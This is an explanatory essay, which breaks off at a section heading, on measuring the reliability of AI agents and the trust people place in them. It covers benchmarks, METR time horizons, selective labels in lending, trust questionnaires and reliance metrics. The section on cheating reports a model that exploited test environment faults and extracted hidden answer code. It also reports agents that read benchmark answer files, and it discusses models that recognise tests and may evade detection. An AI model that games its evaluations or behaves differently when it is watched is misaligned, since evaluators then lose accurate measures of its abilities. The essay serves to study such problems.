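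Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, although all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has improved less. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. A bank using such an agent would do no better by sending its low-confidence readings to a human than by sending readings chosen at random.

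### Can one score combine these measures?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability (their term for the quality of stated confidence) into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure. Their main finding is that over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

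Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy ranging from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but reliability ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87. The bottom agent fails five tasks in six and still gets 0.69, partly because failing every time counts as consistent. The researchers intended the measure to be independent of accuracy, so 0.69 does not mean that the agent works 69 per cent of the time. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score but hardly distinguishes the bottom agent, at 0.92, from the top one, at 0.94. Some of the apparent stagnation may therefore come from how the score is built.

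The separate results are more convincing. For example, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Even these results needed a correction, because the first version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, an error that four readers noticed independently.

### How high is the success bar?

METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes. It then works out the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate.

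On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The model would therefore fail about one in five tasks that take a person roughly half an hour, even though the first figure suggests it could be given half a day's work.

A bank would want a much higher success rate than 80 per cent. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The two figures above imply a factor of about 1.5, which gives a horizon of roughly 2 minutes at 95 per cent success. This is an extrapolation, not a METR result, and the curve may well have a different shape for such short tasks. But it indicates how fast the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

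The estimates are also imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Two models whose point estimates differ by an hour may therefore have the same actual horizon.

### When the test itself is faulty

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in published software, and automatic tests check each fix. It was the standard measure of programming ability for about a year and a half. Then OpenAI, which had created this version, withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

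OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That comes to at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The top score was then 80.9 per cent, leaving about 19 per cent unsolved, so faulty tests could explain most of the remaining failures. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which made their scores too high.

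OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with tests its models fail, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the original benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

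Faulty benchmark tasks can distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. On the remaining 26, most agents looked better calibrated. An agent that confidently and correctly solves a task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

One way to catch such faults is to check the test itself. Vrdoljak and colleagues release a task only if its grader gives full marks to a known solution and none to unchanged code. For many tasks, they also check that the grader accepts alternative solutions and rejects attempts to cheat. A bank could check its payslip test in a similar way by including some payslips that two people have read independently.

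### One model, two scores

The software that connects a model to a test, known as a harness, can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

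The second harness raised scores even when the model did hardly any reasoning. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in it with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in the standard harness, so the gap reflected both an improved model and different software.

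Both of Astra's scores are correct. Someone comparing models needs the same harness for all of them, but a company about to use Astra needs the result for the software it will run. A bank reading a supplier's accuracy figure for payslips should ask what else was part of the system, such as a second program that checked the totals.

### Cheating, and recognising a test

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how the cheating attempts are treated.

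| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

Each treatment has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the cheating. Discarding it removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a deployer, because a bank's agent that invents a salary to complete a form has failed, even if it could have completed the form honestly.

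Agents can cheat on a test without doing anything that looks like an attack. When Princeton audited its own tests, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers to the GAIA benchmark, and that many had looked up the answers on public websites. Princeton has since blocked both methods.

The same audit found that some file paths contained the name GAIA, which revealed to the agents that they were taking a well-known test. This matters if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Until 2015, for example, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only there. A language model may learn such behaviour in training, without anyone programming it, if test-like situations reward particular conduct.

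So far, there is clearer evidence that models recognize tests than that this changes their results. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, but its published summary doesn't estimate how much this affected the results. METR worries that future models with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection, and says that a test before release can't settle this without deep access to the developer's systems. Removing clues such as file names helps a little. The bank can do better by mixing payslips with known salaries into the agent's ordinary work, much as it can plant known errors among its appeals.

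### Loan repayment has no answer key

A bank can check its credit-scoring model only against the people it lent to, because it can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A benchmark doesn't have this problem because it includes an answer for every task, even if some answers are wrong.

Outcomes can be missing for most of the cases in a dataset. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender, which received 390,644 usable applications in 2012. It made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644, or 16 per cent, ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. If LendingClub had lent to everyone, the default rate could in principle have been anything from 2 to 89 per cent.

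*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a model only on approved applicants misstates both its accuracy and its fairness for applicants as a whole. The test data leaves out people who were wrongly refused, so a model could turn away thousands of them and still have excellent test results.

Lenders have long used "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, based on the behaviour of similar people who got loans. The method assumes that approved and refused applicants with similar files would repay at similar rates. Suppose two applicants have identical files, and an officer approves one because she mentioned savings that the form doesn't ask about. If people with such savings repay more often, the approved applicants are a poor guide to the refused ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026)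 notes that Crook and Banasik tested this assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) uses data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. It argues that these data are not enough to determine what reject inference is supposed to correct. The criticism is more persuasive because its author had helped write an earlier analysis that applied such a correction to the same applications.

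A model's agreement with past decisions doesn't show that it is reliable. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scoring model for small Malaysian businesses. Its developers applied it to 264 rejected applicants, and it rated 97 per cent of them as high risk. The model mostly agrees with the earlier refusals, but both could be wrong about the same applicants.

When a lender rejects an applicant, there may be no hidden repayment outcome to discover. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between an outcome that exists for everyone but remains hidden for rejected applicants and one that comes into existence only when the lender accepts someone. The second reading is somewhat plausible for loans, because whether a person repays depends partly on the amount and interest rate the lender would have set.

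The most direct remedy is to lend to some people the model would refuse. The bank could choose 200 at random from applicants with an estimated repayment chance of 70 to 80 per cent, just below its threshold. If 170 of them repay, the true rate for this group is about 85 per cent, give or take 5 points, and the model has been underestimating their chance of repaying. The 30 defaults would cost the bank up to $150,000 on loans of $5,000 each. They would also leave 30 people with debts they couldn't pay, so the bank should keep the loans small and tell applicants about the trial. The bank would still learn nothing about people with estimates below 70 per cent, and it would wait years for the result.

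### What a usable figure has to state

To be usable, a reliability figure has to be reported with the task, the test conditions, the bar for success and the uncertainty. "Our system is 90 per cent reliable" leaves all of these out, so it is impossible to act on. The bank's two systems might have entries like these.

| | Payslip agent | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read an applicant's annual salary | Estimate the chance that a borrower repays within three years |
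| Conditions | 2,000 payslips drawn at random from last quarter, including photos, in the bank's own software | 10,000 borrowers approved under the current policy; refused applicants excluded |
| Success bar | Correct to the dollar in all five runs | Average estimate within 3 points of the repayment rate |
| Result | 94% | Estimated 90%, actual 91% |
| Uncertainty | 93% to 95% | 0.6 points either way for approved applicants, unknown for refused ones |

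A bank should set minimum requirements before it sees a system's test results, or it will be tempted to choose requirements that the system already meets. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting them in advance and keeping the measures separate instead of merging them into one score. It also recommends that test reports include how severe the errors were and which ones kept recurring.

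The second column gives a loan officer good reason to rely on the model's estimates for people like the bank's existing borrowers. It contains no evidence about whether the model's estimate is reliable for the woman whose application was refused.

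## What do trust questionnaires measure?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers who want to know how much a loan officer trusts the bank's model usually ask her. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most widely used one is a list of 12 statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, with systems such as automated aircraft in mind.

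People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the 12 statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and the other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". Suppose the officer gives the negative statements 2, 2, 3, 4 and 3, and the positive ones 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Researchers usually compute a single score by subtracting each negative rating from 8, which here gives 6, 6, 5, 4 and 5, and then averaging all 12 numbers. Her trust score is 60/12, or 5 out of 7.

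The statements came from a study of words. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how seven students of linguistics or English helped collect words related to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely 96 such words related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people rated how similar 30 words, including "love" and "sneaky", were to one another, making 435 pairwise comparisons each. The researchers grouped the words that people had found similar and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that also contained "friendship" and "love".

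Nobody in these studies rated an actual system. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by checking whether people rely on a system less and rate it lower as it gets worse. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) adds that the researchers tested words, but the final scale uses statements, and it is unclear whether they tested those.

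### Consistency and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, whether or not the AI system itself is reliable. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) obtained an alpha of 0.94 or 0.95 for their 12 statements in each of four studies. However, asking nearly the same thing several times can also easily produce a high alpha. Their short version has only three statements, about being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it, and its alpha was 0.97.

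Factor structure is the number of separate attitudes behind the answers. If all 12 statements in a questionnaire measure one attitude, the answers to them should rise and fall together from person to person, apart from some noise. The questionnaire has construct validity if that attitude is trust. One way to check is to have people rate good and bad systems and see whether the ratings differ.

Scharowski and colleagues did this with 1,485 US residents, who each watched two videos of AI systems. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that the sky was brown. They scored the positive and negative statements separately, without reverse-scoring any.

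| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Self-driving car, no failure | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Self-driving car, seemingly not slowing for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

McGrath and colleagues found similar gaps with written scenarios, using the single score. An assistant that recommended a good phone plan scored 5.03, compared with 3.38 for one that recommended a bad plan. Scores also fell when the assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so, so the scores depend on honesty as well as performance.

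These tests are easy to pass because the contrasts are so stark. A question about whether people liked the AI would probably have passed too. A bank needs to know whether the ratings would distinguish a model that is right 92 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 people in the UK one of five sets of 15 predictions by an AI system that assesses skin lesions. The sets differed in quality, but which set people saw explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in their scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire. The questionnaire may not be the only reason for this, because participants did not know the correct diagnoses and the sets may not have differed much. But loan officers are often in a similar position, because they seldom find out quickly whether a decision was right.

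### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the more closely people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust. The correlation was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect opposition. This is good evidence about what the words mean, but it doesn't show that a person who trusts a system can't also distrust it.

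When people rated actual AI systems in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the correlation was weaker, at −0.70. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between good and bad systems. Among people who saw systems of the same quality, the published figures imply a correlation of only about −0.5. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust also fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. On a common measure of misfit, the error fell from 0.157 to 0.103, which is still above the cutoff of 0.06 for a good fit.

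The wording of the statements could also produce two factors on its own. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. Both validation papers acknowledge this, but Scharowski and colleagues advise against ever combining the statements into one score, while McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, kept the single score.

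Separate scores seem better because they preserve information and take no extra work. An officer who trusts the model on salaried applicants but distrusts it on the self-employed might average 6 on both the trust and the distrust statements. A new colleague with no opinion yet might average 2 on both. Their single scores would be 4.3 and 3.7, so both would look lukewarm, even though the officer has a definite view of where the model fails and her colleague needs training.

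### Scales written for AI

Newer questionnaires differ mainly in what respondents judge. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues, and *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) uses one by Katase. *Talk2AI* (2026) uses the Trust in Large Language Models Instrument (TILLMI), and *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) uses an eight-item scale about the language model a person uses most.

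| Scale | What people judge | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choung and colleagues | One AI system, both as a tool and in more human terms | The named AI "is likely reliable" |
| Katase | AI in general, with separate factors for trust and distrust | "AI sometimes deceives people" |
| TILLMI | Language models in general | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" |
| Eight-item scale | Eight qualities of one's main language model, including fairness and privacy | "I trust my primary LLM will handle my personal data securely and confidentially" |

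A bank would learn little about its own model from a statement about AI in general. The eight-item scale is more specific, but its total, from 0 to 80, doesn't show how each quality was rated. Someone who gives four qualities 10 out of 10 and the other four 0 gets the same total, 40, as someone who gives all eight a 5.

Scales written for AI take much from older ones. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) started from 63 existing items, some about trust between people, and supplemented them with interviews and focus groups. Choung and colleagues drew on ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues had proposed for human trust. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so respondents hardly distinguished them. The fit, with an error of 0.106, was also no better than for the old scale.

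### Is 5 out of 7 too much trust?

The officer's score of 5 might mean too much trust, too little or the right amount, because no rule converts it into an error rate. In a study by Scharowski and colleagues, viewers gave a chatbot that made no errors only 4.57 on one seven-point trust questionnaire and 5.49 on another. Since the two scores differ by almost a point, we can't use either to work out how often people expect the chatbot to be right.

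Ventura and colleagues tried to compare trust scores with accuracy by converting their five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1. They treated the lowest possible rating as zero, so the average of 3.89 became about 0.73. Dividing 3.89 by 5 would have given 0.78. If the system were right 75 per cent of the time, people would appear to trust it slightly too little under the first conversion and slightly too much under the second.

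The questionnaire may also push scores up. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the 12-item scale for bias and found that it is skewed towards positive ratings (*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*). Comparisons between scores can still be useful. If officers average 5 in January and 4 in June on the same questionnaire, their trust has probably fallen, even if both scores are too high.

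To find out whether trust is too high, the bank has to ask for a prediction it can check. It could ask the officer how many of the next 100 payslips its AI agent will read correctly, to the dollar. If she says 97 and the agent gets 90 right, she expected seven too many. The bank should also ask about clean scans and phone photos separately. An officer who answers 90 per 100 for each type may be right about the average, but if the agent reads only 70 per cent of photos correctly, she expects 20 too many correct readings per 100 photos.

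Some researchers already ask for percentages. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale by Schaefer that asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to estimate the accuracy of each prediction from 0 to 100 and gave a bonus for the best estimates. These estimates correlated at 0.87 with trust ratings, so both may partly reflect the same general impression. Still, the researchers could compare the accuracy estimates with how the system performed.

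Such a question covers only part of trust, because it leaves out how bad an error would be and whether the bank would correct it. It also does not work for refusals, because there is no known correct answer to check them against.

### Ratings that move when the system does not

Trust ratings can rise without any change in the system. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about labels indicating that auditors had found an AI system trustworthy. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use the AI, especially where the stakes were high. This reaction is sensible if the audit was thorough, but respondents had no way to check, so an undeserved label would probably have had much the same effect.

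A human-like presentation can do the same. In *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), people in a driving simulator reported more trust in a self-driving car when it had a name, a gender and a voice than when it had none of these.

The wording of a system's answers also affects how people rate it, even on questions that can be checked against its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Because people gave percentages, the researchers could see that the increase in confidence was unjustified, whereas a rise from 4 to 5 on a trust scale would have been ambiguous.

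What people read before using a system can affect their trust almost as much as what the system does. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five introductions, some with examples or warnings about the system's limitations. The introduction explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust in individual predictions, and the set of predictions participants saw explained about 6 per cent.

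### Why ask about attitudes at all?

People who distrust a system may refuse to use it, however good it is. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) describes trust as a reliable predictor of AI adoption across domains. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, a statistical model that included trust scores explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use the AI. This probably overstates the link between trust and behaviour. People answered the questions about trust and intentions in one sitting, and intention statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" are close to statements about trust. McGrath and colleagues also point out that people don't always act on their intentions.

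Questionnaires can also show concerns that don't appear in usage figures. If an officer who follows every score gives a 6 to "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs", the bank at least knows to ask why. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) sorts distrust in Reddit discussions into kinds such as unreliability, opaqueness and malevolence. These call for different responses, because better accuracy won't reassure someone who thinks the bank means her harm.

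Behavioural measures suit the officer much better than the refused applicant, who never chose whether to use the model. Her behaviour reveals little about whether she trusts it, which is another reason to use a questionnaire.

### What a national percentage tells a developer

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), including about their willingness to trust AI systems. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, paid for part of the work, though the university researchers conducted it independently. The researchers describe 54 per cent of people as "wary" about trusting AI. In advanced economies 39 per cent trust it, compared with 57 per cent in emerging ones.

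The report says that three in five people in advanced economies are "unwilling or unsure" about trusting AI, which includes people who haven't made up their minds. But the university's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, says that more than half of people are "unwilling" to trust it. A developer who read only the announcement would expect much firmer opposition than the survey found.

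People in the survey have more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society, so a developer may not gain many people's trust by publishing another accuracy score. Use is also a poor sign of trust. In advanced economies, 58 per cent of people use AI regularly and 39 per cent trust it, so at least 19 per cent use it regularly without trusting it.

A developer can't learn from the percentage whether people trust its product too much or too little. "AI systems" could mean a chatbot to one respondent and a credit-scoring model to another, and the two may deserve very different levels of trust. The gap between 39 and 57 per cent doesn't show that either group of countries has the right level of trust, because people there may use different systems or interpret rating scales differently. A campaign that raised the figure from 39 to 57 per cent would help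 sales, but some of the new trust might be misplaced if the systems stayed the same.

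## Do people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system only roughly predict how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's recommendations, so the ratings explained about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Researchers therefore have to observe people's decisions to find out whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice.

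In the usual experiment, a person decides a case, sees the AI's advice, then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed this design from older research on how people use human advisers. Recording the first decision shows whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI changed their mind or already agreed.

The bank could run such an experiment on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows. Each officer says whether the borrower repaid, sees the model's answer, and answers again. Suppose an officer's first answers compare with the model's like this:

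| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 50 | 10 |
| Officer wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

The officer gets 60 loans right on her own and the model gets 80. They disagree about 40 loans, and the model is right about 30 of those. (If both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer.) Five measures describe what she does next:

- **Agreement rate:** the share of her final answers that match the model's.
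- **Over-reliance:** she gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one.
- **Under-reliance:** she keeps a wrong answer although the model's is right.
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the 30 loans that only the model got right, the share on which she switches to its answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the 10 loans that only she got right, the share on which she keeps her own answer.

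Two hypothetical officers, Anna and Beth, both start from these first answers. Anna always follows the model. Beth switches to the model's answer on 24 of the 30 loans and keeps her own on 8 of the 10.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 86% |
| Over-reliance | 10 loans | 2 loans |
| Under-reliance | 0 loans | 6 loans |
| RAIR | 1 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0 | 0.8 |
| Final answers right | 80% | 82% |

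Anna catches none of the model's 20 errors, even if her trust is perfectly calibrated because she knows it gets exactly 80 of the 100 loans right.

Beth rejects eight of the model's wrong answers but also six of its correct ones, so she gets only two more cases right than the model does. Rejecting advice improves on the model's accuracy only if an officer rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. That is hard when the model is right in three-quarters of the disagreements. An officer who rejects ten of its 30 correct answers can't do better than the model, even if she rejects every wrong one.

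### Three ways to count over-reliance

Researchers don't agree on how to define appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured it through behaviour, and found three views of what it means.

Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the person's final decision with the AI's advice and ignores the person's first decision. Another ten use the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, which leave out every case where the person and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement. The remaining two studies measure whether the AI's influence helped or harmed, a view known as dominance. Its terms can be confusing at first, since Beth's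 24 correct switches count as "beneficial over-reliance".

The choice of view can greatly change the over-reliance rate. On the traditional view, Beth accepts 12 of the model's 20 wrong answers, a rate of 60 per cent. Ten of those 12 are mistakes that she and the model made independently. If researchers count only the ten loans that she alone got right, she switched to the model's wrong answer on two, a rate of 20 per cent. A formula in the review's appendix divides those two mistakes by all 40 disagreements, which gives 5 per cent. Two papers could therefore report rates of 60 and 5 per cent for identical behaviour.

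### When following everything is the best policy

If nothing in the files distinguishes the model's mistakes from its correct answers, Anna should follow it every time, even though her RSR of zero suggests over-reliance, because the model has a 75 per cent chance of being right in each disagreement. An officer who accepted its answer on 26 of the 40 disputed loans, as Beth did, but chose them at random would get about 73 answers right, compared with Anna's 80. Schemmer and colleagues accept that always following the better party is correct if errors are random and undetectable. However, they count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, and Anna's score only equals the model's.

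Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. For example, a third officer, Clara, switches to the model's answer on 20 of the 30 loans and keeps her own answer on 5 of the 10, so she gets 75 loans right. Under the usual definition, she accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones, which suggests that her main problem is over-reliance. Yet she would have got five more loans right by always following the model.

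Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right. A person over-relies if they are above that level and under-relies if they are below it. Clara follows the model in 25 of 40 disagreements. If the files contain no clues, the ideal decision-maker would follow it in all 40, so Clara under-relies.

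Usually there are some clues about when the model is wrong. Suppose 12 of the 40 disputed loans went to self-employed people, and the model is right on only 4 of those but on 26 of the other 28. The best policy is to follow the model except on the self-employed, which gives 84 right answers. This is the benchmark, the most anyone could expect to get right with that information. The baseline is 80, the score from either always or never following the model, whichever is better. Beth got 82 right, so she achieved half of the possible gain from 80 to 84.

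Her shortfall of two loans has two causes. She follows the model in 26 disagreements, when the best policy follows it in 28. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 26 times would average about 82.3, so 1.7 of the two loans come from following it too seldom. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 0.3 is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. (They express both as a share of the possible gain, which here is four loans.)

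The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations hadn't improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this caused little of the loss, most of which came from misjudging which advice to accept. A general warning to be more sceptical would have done little for them, whereas information about where the AI tends to fail might have helped.

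They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the participants' opinions as well as the AI's. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing people improving on the AI.

The benchmark is the weak point of this approach. If every file is different, no case recurs often enough to show how likely the model is to be right about it. The main estimate in these reanalyses treats the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which makes people look worse at telling cases apart than they may be. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. A bank would face the same problem and would need many old loans to establish what a careful officer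 could have noticed.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw highlighted words that LIME, the method described earlier for explaining single decisions, had picked out as important. The AI was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them.

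| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30% | 39% |
| RSR | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighted words made people accept correct advice more often, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people weren't just following the AI more, because they still rejected wrong advice about as often. The evidence for this is rather thin, since by the paper's own statistics the true change in RSR could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. People with the AI did not do significantly better than people alone in either group, but the small gain in accuracy with highlighted words differed significantly from the small loss without them. The trust ratings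 hardly differed, so on their own they would not have revealed the difference in accuracy or the rise in RAIR.

The RAIR of 30 per cent, which the paper describes as a severe share of under-reliance, might not be under-reliance at all on Guo and colleagues' definition. The AI judged half of these reviews correctly and people judged slightly more than half correctly, so anyone who couldn't spot the AI's mistakes would have done best to ignore it.

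Other experiments have found that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is good or bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent compared with explanations that listed important features. They also lowered RSR by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but one would expect this pattern if the examples were mainly persuasive.

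*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that draws on several types of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points among people who saw a single verdict and by 3.8 points among those who saw the verdict broken down by type of data. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the overall score for appropriate reliance.

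*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. The explanations might then keep her from dismissing good advice without encouraging her to accept bad advice the rest of the time. To do this, the bank would first have to work out how much each officer trusts the model at any given moment.

### Making people think first

An explanation can help people notice an AI's error only if they examine it, which takes effort. Some designers therefore make people think before they see the AI's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one version people made their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared, in another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they had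 to ask for it.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a bank might find that these designs mainly help its most careful officers.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, second opinions, and explanations that set out a deduction as interventions with a positive influence. They list highlighted features, examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI had a negative influence. They count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects, and six with no explicit effect. Most entries in the list rest on one or two studies, so it is only a guide to what is worth trying.

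In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided before they saw the AI's advice, which is one of the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues found to reduce over-reliance. A loan officer who sees the score at the top of the file does not decide first, so the experiments may understate how readily she would follow a wrong score.

Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others saw it only after making their own. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, which is some evidence against the worry that seeing the AI's prediction first makes people less accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and think this conclusion needs another look, because the best achievable results differed between the groups.

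### Showing what the AI doesn't know

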